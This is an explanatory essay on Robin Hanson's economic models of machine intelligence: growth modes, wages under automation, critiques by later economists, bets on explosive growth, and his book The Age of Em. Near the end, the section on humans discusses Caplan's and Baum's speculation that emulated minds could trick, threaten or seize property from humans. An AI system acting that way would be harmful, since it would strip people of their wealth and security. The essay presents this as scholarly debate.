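# Robin Hanson on the economics of machine intelligence: growth modes, wages, emulated minds and AI takeoff

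## Economic history as a sequence of growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has asked since the 1990s what happens to an economy once machines can do people's jobs. Economists who look more than a few years ahead mostly ignore specific technologies, while science-fiction writers and engineers describe the machines carefully but guess at the economics. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson proposes to fill that gap with standard economic tools. His best-known attempt is *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated human minds.

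Hanson starts with world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. At a steady growth rate of 4.7 percent a year, world product has a doubling time of 15 years; at 0.1 percent, it takes about 700 years to double. For most of history, extra production fed extra people, so population grew until the typical person was back near subsistence, an income that just covers the food and shelter needed to survive. Total output and population therefore rose together, so population can serve as a proxy for output before about 1800.

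In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) described two million years of output with a handful of steady growth rates. He called each long period of roughly steady growth a mode and asked what another mode would look like. He revised the paper at least three times in 2000, in March, May and October, and the May revision contains the full argument.

### The data

Brad De Long, an economic historian at Berkeley, supplied most of the numbers. His *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) takes population from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer and income per head from Angus Maddison's estimates, which start in 1820. De Long estimated earlier incomes from population growth, because between 1820 and the Second World War each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. Population grew so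 slowly before 1800 that the estimated incomes are nearly flat, between about $90 and $200 a year (in 1990 dollars) across a million years. His figures for world product before 1800 therefore mostly reflect the size of the population.

De Long also estimated that about three-quarters of present spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth of income per head since then by a further factor of four. Hanson used this adjusted series, which De Long preferred. It shows world product rising 37-fold between 1900 and 2000, compared with about 19-fold in the unadjusted series that De Long also printed.

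Hanson changed only the earliest of De Long's figures. He replaced the three from before 10,000 B.C., which were based on forty-year-old speculation, with two that a more recent genetic study supported: ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 B.C. This gave him 54 data points.

### Two fits

Hanson first tried modeling economic history as a sum of exponentials. A sum of four fitted with an average error of 1.8 percent, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year term matches no obvious era, and seems to be there only because a plain sum makes the transition between modes more abrupt than the industrial revolution was.

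So he replaced the sum with a formula from economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES form, in which a single power *a* sets how sharply one mode gives way to another:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode and y the new one. With *a* = 1, C is the sum of the two. As *a* grows very large, C approaches the larger of x and y, so the switch is instant. Small positive values of *a* make the switch slow. C's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the ratio of the new mode's weight to the old mode's is (y/x)^a. When *a* is small, y must grow far more than x before its weight changes much.

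Three exponentials joined in this way fitted with an average error of 1.7 percent. Hanson obtained these values:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before | Power *a* at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 B.C. | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 B.C. | about 246 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 144 times | 0.094 |

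Hanson interpreted a power above one as a sign that the new mode substituted for the old one, and a power below one as a sign that it complemented it. Farming competed with hunting for the same land and labor, but industry complemented farming, since better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming. In the fitted model, farming's weight in the growth rate rose from 10 to 90 percent in about 2,400 years, less than three of farming's doubling times. The same rise takes industry over 400 years, or nearly seventy of its doubling times.

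That slow transition explains why the table gives a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry when world product was doubling about every 15 years. The economy is still heading toward the 6.3-year figure. In 2000 industry's weight was about 45 percent, which implies a doubling time of about 14 years for the whole economy. The contributions of the old and new modes become equal only in 2020. As Hanson points out, this has the odd consequence that much of the modern non-farming economy has to count as part of the "old" mode.

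Hanson looked for the source of the industrial growth mode among things that were already growing at its speed while the economy still grew at the old rate. Scientific journals fit, having doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that the industrial mode is fundamentally a new way of creating and spreading knowledge through networks of specialists. Such a fast-growing sector could exist within a slow-growing economy for a long time before anyone noticed its effect on total output. His simplest suggestion for why the industrial mode did not start earlier is that a new mode needs an economy of some minimum size or density.

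### From three modes to a fourth

If the next growth mode speeds up growth by about as much as earlier ones did, its doubling time can be estimated by dividing industry's doubling time by a past speedup. Farming's doubling time was 909 years and industry's is 6.3 years, a speedup of about 144. Repeating that speedup would give a doubling time of about 16 days, or 2.3 weeks. The speedup from hunting to farming was larger, 224,000 / 909 or about 246, and repeating it would give about 9 days, or 1.3 weeks. Hanson also compared hunting with the growth of animal brains, the largest of which doubled about every 34 million years over the past 550 million years. Hunting grew about 150 times faster than that, and the same speedup from industry would give 2.1 weeks.

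Hanson called the result "remarkably precise", but much of the precision comes from the CES form. The sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, but its 58-year term splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps. The same procedure then gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past jump repeats.

The date of the next growth mode is even less certain. If industry multiplies world product by as much as hunting or farming did, then in the CES fit the next mode was due in 1976 or 1996. Hanson could get 2067 or 2075 by counting how many times each mode's own term doubled while that mode was dominant, and 2072 or 2120 by comparison with animal brains.

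Hal Finney's 2004 mailing-list post *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* shares an essay in which Hanson sketches how people would experience the next change in growth mode. The essay assumes a transition as gradual, in relative terms, as the industrial one. In this scenario, world growth is 6 percent in 2040, a noticeable 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044, 150 percent in 2045 and 500 percent in 2046. People who wait for proof before arranging an income other than wages would have perhaps three years to do so.

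Hanson tested his fits against data he had held back. Using only the data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise in world product by 2000, and the CES form, which he prefers, forecast a 22-fold rise. The actual rise was 37-fold. The CES forecast fell short mainly because it put the crossover to industry at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time, 6.4 years, hardly differed. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than it estimates the dates of transitions.

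This test is less demanding than it looks. The 37-fold rise includes De Long's multiplier for new goods, which also steepens the data before 1900. More important, the industrial speed-up was well under way by 1900, so the fits only had to extend a transition already present in the data, while the forecast of a fourth mode has to predict one that is not. A closer analogue would be to forecast industry's doubling time from 1700, knowing only hunting and farming. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by 246, the ratio between the hunting and farming doubling times, gives 3.7 years. The fitted doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, and the shortest that world product has sustained for decades is about 15 years.

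### Whether the inference holds

Laid out as an argument, the forecast goes roughly like this:

1. World product has grown in a few exponential modes, with fairly short transitions between them.
2. If there is another transition, it will resemble the earlier ones in size and timing.
3. No limit on growth gets in the way first.
4. So, probably within a century, the world economy will start doubling every few weeks.

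The main alternative to growth modes is continuous acceleration. Kremer had found that, until about 1950, the growth rate of population rose roughly in proportion to population itself. The mechanism is that more people have more ideas, which support more people. Such growth traces a hyperbola and becomes infinite at a finite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Hanson's own best hyperbola for world product goes to infinity in 2004 and has an average error of 10 percent, far worse than his growth-mode fits. But it has only two or three adjustable numbers, while each of those fits has eight, so some of the gap is to be expected. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots the same De Long series, without the new-goods multiplier, and interprets it as growth rates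 rising roughly in line with the size of the economy.

David Roodman tested acceleration more fairly in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2020. He let the growth rate rise with some power of world product, added random shocks whose effects carry forward through time, and fitted the model to data since 10,000 B.C. Most of the actual history falls between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his simulated histories. Projected forward, the median simulation becomes infinite in 2047, which Roodman takes as a sign of instability, not a literal prediction. Fitted only to data through 1700, the model puts actual output in 1820 at the 95th percentile, and it also underestimates output in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990 it has overestimated output. The accompanying technical paper (Roodman 2020) reports both errors. The underestimates around the industrial revolution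 look like the kind of break that Hanson's modes allow for.

The older data probably can't settle anything. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 B.C. to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend, and judged that a one-off transition around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well. Garfinkel was criticizing Kremer, but the problem also affects Hanson's estimate of when farming took over, which relies on De Long's table. The table has eleven dates in that period, all with Kremer's populations. The evidence for the hunting mode is even weaker, since the mode is little more than a line through three population guesses.

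Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended acceleration in a reply to Garfinkel. He granted that the figures for A.D. 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he argued that three exponentials need more parameters and fit the comparatively good data after 1500 badly, and that people take them seriously mostly because of a folk sense that the two great revolutions were sudden. He did allow that farming could have caused a real break. If total food is what people find plus what they farm, growth jumps when farmed food overtakes found food. He saw no comparably simple story for industry.

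Hanson also checks his model against prehistory in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Testing My Growth Model*. He says the model implies smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago, and so no creative explosion around 50,000 years ago. He cites discoveries of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artifacts typical of much later sites. Those finds count against a sudden revolution, but they support continuous acceleration equally well. The post also treats the shift to farming as about as smooth as the shift to industry, whereas the paper's CES fit made the shift to farming much sharper.

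The assumption that transitions resemble one another rests on even less evidence. Two of the speed-ups come from data on world product, and the third comes from animal brains, which Hanson concedes are not directly comparable. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky sees no strong reason why modes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed, and calls the extrapolation reasonable but "merely a best guess". More usefully, he argues that the choice between modes and acceleration matters less than the debate suggests, since explosive growth this century is plausible under either. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues similarly that because growth has sped up greatly before, for reasons nobody fully understands, another speed-up deserves some probability. That seems about right, but it is a much weaker claim than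 a forecast of a two-week doubling time. Garfinkel's reading, that there was a one-off transition, would do more damage to Hanson's forecast, because a single unrepeated event is little evidence of whether another is coming.

Hanson allows that the economy may be near some ceiling on growth rates. Finney raised a more pointed objection from Hanson's own work. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had argued that the world takes a long time to absorb even very broadly useful technologies like the computer, so no single one is likely to set off very fast growth. That essay put the shift to fast growth about a century and a half away. Hanson replies in the 2004 piece that labor is special because about 70 percent of world income pays for it and its supply grows only as fast as population. Machines that could do nearly all human work (emulations were his candidate) would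 remove that limit on growth, and he works out the consequences in his 1998 model of machine intelligence.

### The forecast since 1998

Hanson's forecasts have varied with his choice of fit. In June 1998, when he announced an early draft in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. That September, just after Finney had summarized the argument as a two-year doubling time within a few decades, Hanson said in *Singularity: The Trendline Argument* (1998) that he gave it "substantial credence" but that it left much uncertainty. By March 2000 he was forecasting a doubling time measured in weeks, and in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000) he said that he now "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century. In the abstract of a later version of the draft, he wrote more cautiously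 that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

The May 2000 revision cited forecasts by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil that desktop computers would match the raw computing power of a human brain in the mid-2020s, and added that doubling times might then fall to a year or so. Even a two-year doubling time requires growth of 41 percent a year, and the world economy of 2026 is growing far more slowly than that. The 50-year window of the first forecast runs until 2048, so the lack of a jump so far does not refute it.

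Growth within the industrial mode is more informative. The sum of exponentials implies that world product should have kept doubling every 15 years, while the CES fit implies that growth should have sped up, reaching a doubling time of about 12.5 years by 2020. In Roodman's figures for Open Philanthropy, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. De Long's allowance for new goods, spread evenly over two centuries, adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. That would shorten the doubling time to about 16 years, closing part of the gap but probably not all of it.

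This affects the two-week figure because industry's doubling time enters the calculation twice, as the starting point and in the ratio to farming. With 6.3 years, the next doubling time is 16 days. With 15 years, the ratio falls to about 60 and the next doubling time is three months; with 19 years, it is nearly five months. Hanson's 2008 restatement for engineers, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, contains a similar mismatch. In the passage that Econlib (2008) quoted, he starts from an economy that doubles every 15 years, speeds it up by 60 to 250 times, and arrives at a doubling time of a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

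## Growth and wages when machines can replace workers

Hanson modeled how machine workers could speed up growth. He announced the model to a mailing list on September 30, 1998, as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The full paper is titled *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

Economists have recognized since David Ricardo in 1821 that machines able to replace workers directly could transform wages and population. So far, machines have mostly complemented workers by making their jobs more valuable, and demand for skilled labor has risen. Many computer researchers expect machines to eventually become substitutes and take over those jobs. Horses went through both stages, as carriages made them more useful and cars later replaced them. Hanson wanted a single model that could produce both outcomes.

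### The basic model

Hanson starts from a standard production equation:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is yearly output, A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With α = 0.25, for example, 1 percent more labor gives about 0.25 percent more output.

An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it, with other inputs fixed. For labor, this is αY/L. Competition pushes the wage to this level because employers keep hiring until another worker would add no more than the wage. Adding ordinary computers raises Y without changing L, so it raises wages.

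Hanson adds machine intelligence to this model by letting L = H + U, where H is human labor and U is the labor of machines that can do the same work. A unit of U costs the same as an ordinary computer, and this price, P, falls steadily over time.

A computer has to earn enough to cover both the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper. Its yearly earnings must therefore equal its price times the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which prices are falling. If prices halve every two years, they fall at a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a machine worker that costs $100,000 then has to earn about $45,000 a year.

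While computers are expensive, human wages are below the amount a machine worker would have to earn to cover its cost, so nobody builds machine workers. U is zero, the wage is αY/H, and wages rise with output per person, as they have in the past. Eventually P falls far enough to make machine workers profitable, and investors keep building them until the wage has dropped to that amount. From then on, the wage falls with P. With steady growth and a constant interest rate, it halves every two years, just as computer prices do.

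### From 4.3 to 45 percent growth

Growth in output is growth in technology plus the growth of each input, weighted by its exponent. With a constant interest rate, ordinary capital grows as fast as output. Computers grow faster than output, by the rate at which their price falls. Before machine intelligence, labor grows only as fast as the human population, but afterwards it grows as fast as computers do. Writing g for a yearly growth rate and solving for the growth of output gives:

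g_Y = (g_A + α̃ g_H − γ̃ g_P) / (1 − β − γ̃)

Here α̃ is the weight on labor that only humans can supply, and γ̃ is the weight on everything computers can supply. Before the change these are α and γ, and afterwards α̃ is zero and γ̃ is α + γ.

Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with population growing 1.5 percent a year, technology growing 1 percent and computer prices halving every two years, so that g_P is about −0.347. Before machine intelligence:

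g_Y = (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.0207 / 0.48 = 4.3 percent

That is a doubling time of 16 years. With machine intelligence:

g_Y = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.104 / 0.23 = 45 percent

In this scenario, world product doubles every 18 months. The 45 percent is a continuous rate, which compounds to about 57 percent over a year. The top of the fraction is five times larger because falling computer prices affect 27 percent of production instead of 2 percent. The bottom is about half as large because the economy can reinvest its output in more labor as well as more capital.

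The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Case | Growth with machine intelligence | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's main values | 45% | 18 months |
| Computer prices halve every four years | 25% | 34 months |
| Human-only jobs keep a 5% share | 31% | 27 months |
| α, β and γ all 20% larger | about 150% | under 6 months |

The last row is the most informative. Hanson's three exponents sum to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. If they summed to one, the denominator would be zero after the change and there would be no steady growth rate. Hanson calls his choice conservative because growth theorists often assume constant or increasing returns.

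Hanson expected readers to dismiss such growth rates, so he pointed to his growth-mode forecast as support, though the model doesn't depend on it.

These calculations assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. Hanson also tried a version with learning by doing, in which general technology improves with total past output and computer prices fall with the total past use of computers. He tuned it to give the same 16-year doubling time before machine intelligence. Cutting the human share α̃ from 0.25 to 0.241 then shortens the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is impossible, and the growth rate keeps rising. In this version, machines need to take over only about a twenty-fifth of labor's role to set off runaway growth. The result seems too sensitive to small changes in α̃ to use as a forecast, and Hanson went back to fixed rates for the rest of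 the paper.

### Machines take over one job at a time

In the basic model, computers suddenly become able to do every human job. Hanson's more realistic version ranks jobs from 0 to 1 by how much better humans are at them than computers. Computers do every job below a border *b*, humans do the rest, and the border moves up as computers get cheaper. Each job complements all the others, so a computer that replaces one worker raises the value of everyone else's work.

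The human wage is now proportional to output per person times the share of jobs that humans still hold, (1 − *b*). It also equals a computer's earnings times the human advantage at the border job. Early on, humans hold most jobs and lose them slowly, so wages rise with output, possibly for a long time. Later the computer's falling earnings dominate. If the human advantage has an upper limit, wages must eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. Wages can keep rising only if the human advantage grows without limit, and fast enough, as computers approach the last few jobs.

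Computers could go from doing a quarter of jobs to three-quarters in four years. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th-percentile job as at the 25th. Output per person must then rise ninefold relative to a computer's earnings. A factor of three offsets the larger human advantage, and another factor of three comes from the shrinking share of human jobs. If computer prices halve every two years, they fall by a factor of four in four years, and growth in output per person of 22 percent a year makes up the rest. Over those four years output per person more than doubles, but the human wage falls by about a quarter.

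A third version separates hardware from software and schooling from raw labor, with much the same results. Hanson acknowledges that none of the versions allows for new kinds of jobs.

### Falling wages and rising incomes

The model contains three separate claims rather than a single prediction that everyone gets poorer, and some could be true even if others are false.

Wages fall because a human can't earn more than a machine that does the same work. Hanson notes that wages might fall below human subsistence if machines cost less to run than humans need to live on. The exception is services that people want from a human, perhaps for status. If such jobs keep a fixed 5 percent of output, wages rise again. But labor's share would first have dropped from 25 percent to 5, and at the growth rate in the table, wages would take more than five years to recover.

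Consumption per machine falls because the number of machines grows faster than output. With Hanson's main parameter values, the machine workforce grows about 80 percent a year while output grows 45 percent. This is the Malthusian pattern, in which population grows faster than production. It returns because investors can make new workers as fast as is profitable.

Average human income can meanwhile rise very fast. If humans own a constant fraction of all capital, including the machine workers or the debts those machines owe, their income from it grows as fast as the economy. But humanity could hold a constant fraction while most people own almost nothing, and a rising average doesn't help someone who lives on wages. The model has no separate groups of owners and workers, so it can't be used to work out who would benefit.

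### Scarce inputs and weak links

Economists have since built more detailed models, and they disagree with Hanson mainly about what stays scarce once machines can do the work.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that enough computing power can reproduce any human job and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He finds that in the long run, computers do all the work that growth depends on, and human labor only adds to the total supply of computing power. Workers earn the value of the computing power their work saves. As in Hanson's model, labor's share of income goes to zero.

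But in Restrepo's model wages level off instead of falling forever, and total wages never drop below their level before the machines came. He argues that a group of workers could always withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to. A competitive economy puts workers where they add most to output, so those workers must earn at least that much outside it.

The argument requires that computing power and human skill be the only scarce inputs. Restrepo grants that it fails if workers in the zone also need something like land or energy, since they would have to outbid the AI economy for it. He expects AI to help expand the supply of such things, and shows that wages and land rents together would still rise. Hanson's model has no explicit land or energy, but his exponents leave 0.23 unaccounted for, which could naturally represent inputs in fixed supply. Computers in his model also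 need other capital, so each additional computer adds less output than the one before, and the wage falls accordingly. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that wages could rise or fall under full automation, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

Restrepo is less hopeful than Hanson about human-only jobs. He accepts that people may keep doing some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or live performance, but their pay can't exceed the cost of doing the work by computer, so it doesn't keep rising with output. This limit follows from his assumption that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. Hanson's exception still holds if some customers insist on a human at any price.

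Another objection is to Hanson's production equation, in which a limitless supply of any one input makes output limitless. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that real production has "weak links", tasks that hold everything else back. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had to work with in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), in one of Jones's illustrative calculations AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent.

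Jones and Christopher Tonetti build the idea into a full growth model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates the way the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite, but only around 2060, when machines have taken over the last weak links. The numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic".

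This conflicts with Hanson less than it seems to. His 45 percent applies once machines can do every job, including physical ones, so no human weak links remain. Jones and Tonetti mostly describe the transition to that point, which takes much longer in their model than the four years in Hanson's example. How much longer depends on how soon the hardest jobs to automate are automated. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, largely because the blogger expects earlier automation.

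By contrast, Hanson's assumption of fixed rates of technical progress could understate growth. If machines also do research, growth can feed on itself, as it does in his learning-by-doing version. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops: better technology speeds up research, and higher output pays for more of it. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the paper's simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of other research produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

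Hanson also assumes that investors can produce any kind of capital instantly. With his main parameter values, the machine workforce doubles about every ten months. Chip factories and power stations take years to build today, so growth would probably be slower than the formula implies, at least until machines sped up construction too.

### Bets and early signs

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 on explosive growth against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per head in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest quarterly level reached a year or more earlier. Measuring from that peak means a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and AI systems don't count as people in the per-head figure.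 The 4-to-1 odds imply a 20 percent chance that MacAskill's side wins.

Growth of fifteen percent in a year is well below every case in the table above. If MacAskill's side loses, the United States will not have had a shift of the kind Hanson describes by 2033. That would be evidence against early dates for machine intelligence but hardly against the model, which doesn't predict when machine intelligence will arrive.

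Hanson made a similar offer in December 2014, in *AI Boom Bet Offers*. He reasoned that if software were about to take over many more jobs, demand for hardware to run it should soar. Computer and electronics hardware had shrunk from 2.3 percent of the US economy in 1997 to 1.56 percent in 2012. Hanson offered 20-to-1 odds that this share would not exceed 5 percent by 2025, and one person on Twitter accepted, for $50. The threshold suits his model, in which the share of output going to computers jumps from 2 percent to 27 percent.

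The hardware share never came close, at about 1.3 percent of GDP in 2014 and 1.0 percent in 2024. The industry's value added was $231.5 billion in 2014 and $299.8 billion in 2024, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2025). Hanson also bet Chris Hallquist, $1,200 against $100, that labor's share of US income would not fall below 40 percent by 2025. On January 1, 2025, he noted that he had won but couldn't find Hallquist.

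Hanson wanted to know how much hardware the economy buys, but the hardware series measures the value added by US manufacturers, so a boom in imported chips would barely show. The five largest US technology firms spent about $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, which is more than the whole industry's value added the year before but still little more than 1 percent of GDP. The long decline in the share also fits poorly with Hanson's equation, which implies that computers keep a constant share of income as they get cheaper. In a weak-links model their share can shrink, which fits the data better, although some of the decline may just reflect production moving abroad.

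Hanson and Keller Scholl later analyzed 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 US job types were between 1999 and 2019. Overcoming Bias' *Automation* summarizes the results. Average reported automation didn't change significantly, and neither did the kinds of jobs that were most automated. Twenty-five ordinary job features explained over half the variation in automation, and the strongest was whether equipment sets the pace of work. On average, pay and employment didn't change in jobs that became more automated.

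The finding about average levels is the weakest of these. Experts may have judged each job by the standards of the time, so a job that counted as highly automated in 1999 might have seemed ordinary in 2019. Hanson and Scholl concede that automation could have risen a lot without showing up in the average. The lack of any link with pay or employment is better evidence that machines weren't yet replacing workers on a large scale. In May 2025, Hanson added a note to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, a post on Overcoming Bias, saying that five more years of data had made little difference to the results. Those years include the first widely used chatbots but not the more capable AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

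## The Age of Em: a society of emulated human minds

Hanson's wage model applies to any machine that can do a person's job. He expects the first such machine to be an emulation, or em, which is a computer model of a particular human brain that is accurate enough to behave as that person would. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) assumes that ems become cheap within perhaps a century and describes the resulting world.

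Builders of an em copy a mind that already works, so they don't have to design one as AI researchers do. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared this to porting software. A programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new computer without understanding how the program works. Similarly, engineers could copy a brain if they knew how each small part responds to signals and which parts connect to which, even if they didn't know how the whole brain thinks. But they couldn't redesign a mind they didn't understand, so Hanson allows only a limited set of "tweaks", and most of his social predictions depend on ems staying recognizably human.

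An emulation must do more than sound like a particular person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none, because it reproduces the processes that produced the diary.

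Making ems requires brain scanners, models of brain cells, and fast, cheap computers. Hanson thinks any of the three could be ready last. If cheap enough computers come last, people can see the change coming and many can take part. If good cell models come last, one discovery could start the em era with little warning.

### From uploads to ems

The 1994 article, written for the magazine *Extropy*, called ems "uploads" and already contained most of the argument. In its central example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. She might agree if she expects the copy to find life worth living on a lawyer's wage. The copy could even start out in debt for its own brain and body. Even if most uploads refused such terms, the few who accepted could keep copying themselves until the wage fell to the lowest that any of them would take. Many lawyers would then lose their jobs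 even though the number of lawyers had gone up, and a large fraction of the profession could be copies of one woman.

Hanson left open how far wages would fall. They might stop falling once no capable upload thought another copy worth making, or they might continue down to bare subsistence. He expected selection to push wages lower, because uploads who valued life even when it was hard would make more copies. By 2016 he had given a numerical estimate of the wage and written several hundred more pages on how such workers would live.

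### A thousand hours by tomorrow

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that because firms can copy a trained mind at will, the supply of any skill can meet any demand. As in the 1998 model, competition then drives the wage toward the cost of hardware. Employers also have little reason to hire the second-best worker, since they can have as many copies of the best one as they want.

Suppose a firm needs a thousand hours of contract review by tomorrow. If human lawyers charge $200 an hour, the firm has to find a hundred who are free tonight, brief each of them, and pay for ten hours from each, at least $200,000 in total. It will probably pay more to lure them away from other work.

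Now suppose that the hardware and power to run an em at human speed cost $1 an hour. The prices are invented, but the method is Hanson's. The firm briefs one em lawyer, makes a hundred copies, and has the work done in ten hours for about $1,000 in running costs. If the job can't be split, the firm can run a single em a thousand times faster. Working twelve hours a day, she finishes in 83 days of her own time, which is two hours for the firm. Running costs rise roughly in proportion to speed, so this costs about $2,000, half of it for the time she spends on sleep and leisure.

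The first em lawyer might ask for $150 an hour. But an equally good em who would rather exist at $100 an hour than not exist will take the job for that, and another will take it for $50. Once employers can choose among about 1,000 scanned humans and 1,000 useful tweaks, Hanson expects almost all wages to end up within a factor of four of running costs. In this example, that is at most about $4 an hour, which a human lawyer would have to match to get the work.

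This assumes that enough ems agree to be copied and that they don't organize to keep wages up. Copying also removes most of the extra pay for talent. Hanson explains that firms today economize on lawyers because lawyers cost more than janitors. Ems of both kinds cost about the same, so em firms hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason, quotes this passage in Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*.

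### How ems would live

Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", Hanson's word for all the copies of one original human. Each clan goes by a single name, such as "John". Its members trust one another more than relatives do today, so each clan borrows money, accepts legal liability and bargains over jobs as a unit.

Copies called "spurs" do most of the work. They start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire when it's over. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three because employers pay for little rest, but whatever a spur learns is usually lost. Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a spur as forgetting an afternoon rather than dying, and he expects those who disagree to get less work. Spurs also allow unusual kinds of trust. For example, two ems can each put a copy in a sealed "safe", let the copies discuss a secret, and let out only a single yes or no.

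Typical ems run about a thousand times faster than humans. If humans react in a tenth of a second, these ems react in a tenth of a millisecond, in which light can travel 15 kilometers and back. Hanson therefore takes 15 kilometers as the limit for comfortable virtual reality meetings between ems at that speed, which is one reason he expects ems to crowd into a few very dense cities. Cooling pipes fill about half of each city's volume. Perhaps a fifth of ems do physical tasks, and a body must be about a millimeter tall to keep up with a brain at the typical speed.

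Ems work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, and most are near a peak working age of 50 or more. After a few subjective centuries their minds become too inflexible to compete, and they retire by running at a slower speed. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, calculates the cost of this retirement in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). If a year at human speed costs $100, a year at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents. Savings of $10 at 1 percent interest would pay for it indefinitely, though the retiree would experience only about a week every twenty years.

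Hanson estimates that the em economy would double every month, based on the pattern of past growth modes and how quickly factories could copy themselves. One 3D printer makes half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. Caplan, in his main review on Econlib, calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim", since zoning rules or scarce materials could easily prevent it. He would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. This is a fair objection to giving such rapid growth almost no chance, but it does little to support one month in particular, because a printer that copies itself still needs someone to mine the metal and build the power station.

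### What happens to humans

Humans live on capital instead of wages, as in the 1998 model, though here their share of total wealth falls. If the economy doubled every month, $10,000 that grew at the same rate would become about $41 million in a year. Hanson writes that people with no assets are "likely to starve". Since 1994 he has advised people to move wealth out of future wages and into stocks, real estate and similar assets before ems arrive.

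Hanson compares humans to today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill, partly because both depend on the same laws and banks. Caplan finds this too comforting. Ems would live through about a hundred generations in one human year, so even a 0.5 percent chance per generation of seizing human property compounds to about 40 percent a year. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, expects ems to trick or threaten humans out of their wealth. Hanson replies in *Baum on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that clever people have never taken everything from the less clever, though those clever people didn't think a thousand times faster than everyone else. Hanson claims only a "reasonable hope" and says humans should worry more about what follows the em era, which he expects to last just a year or two.

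### Docile workers

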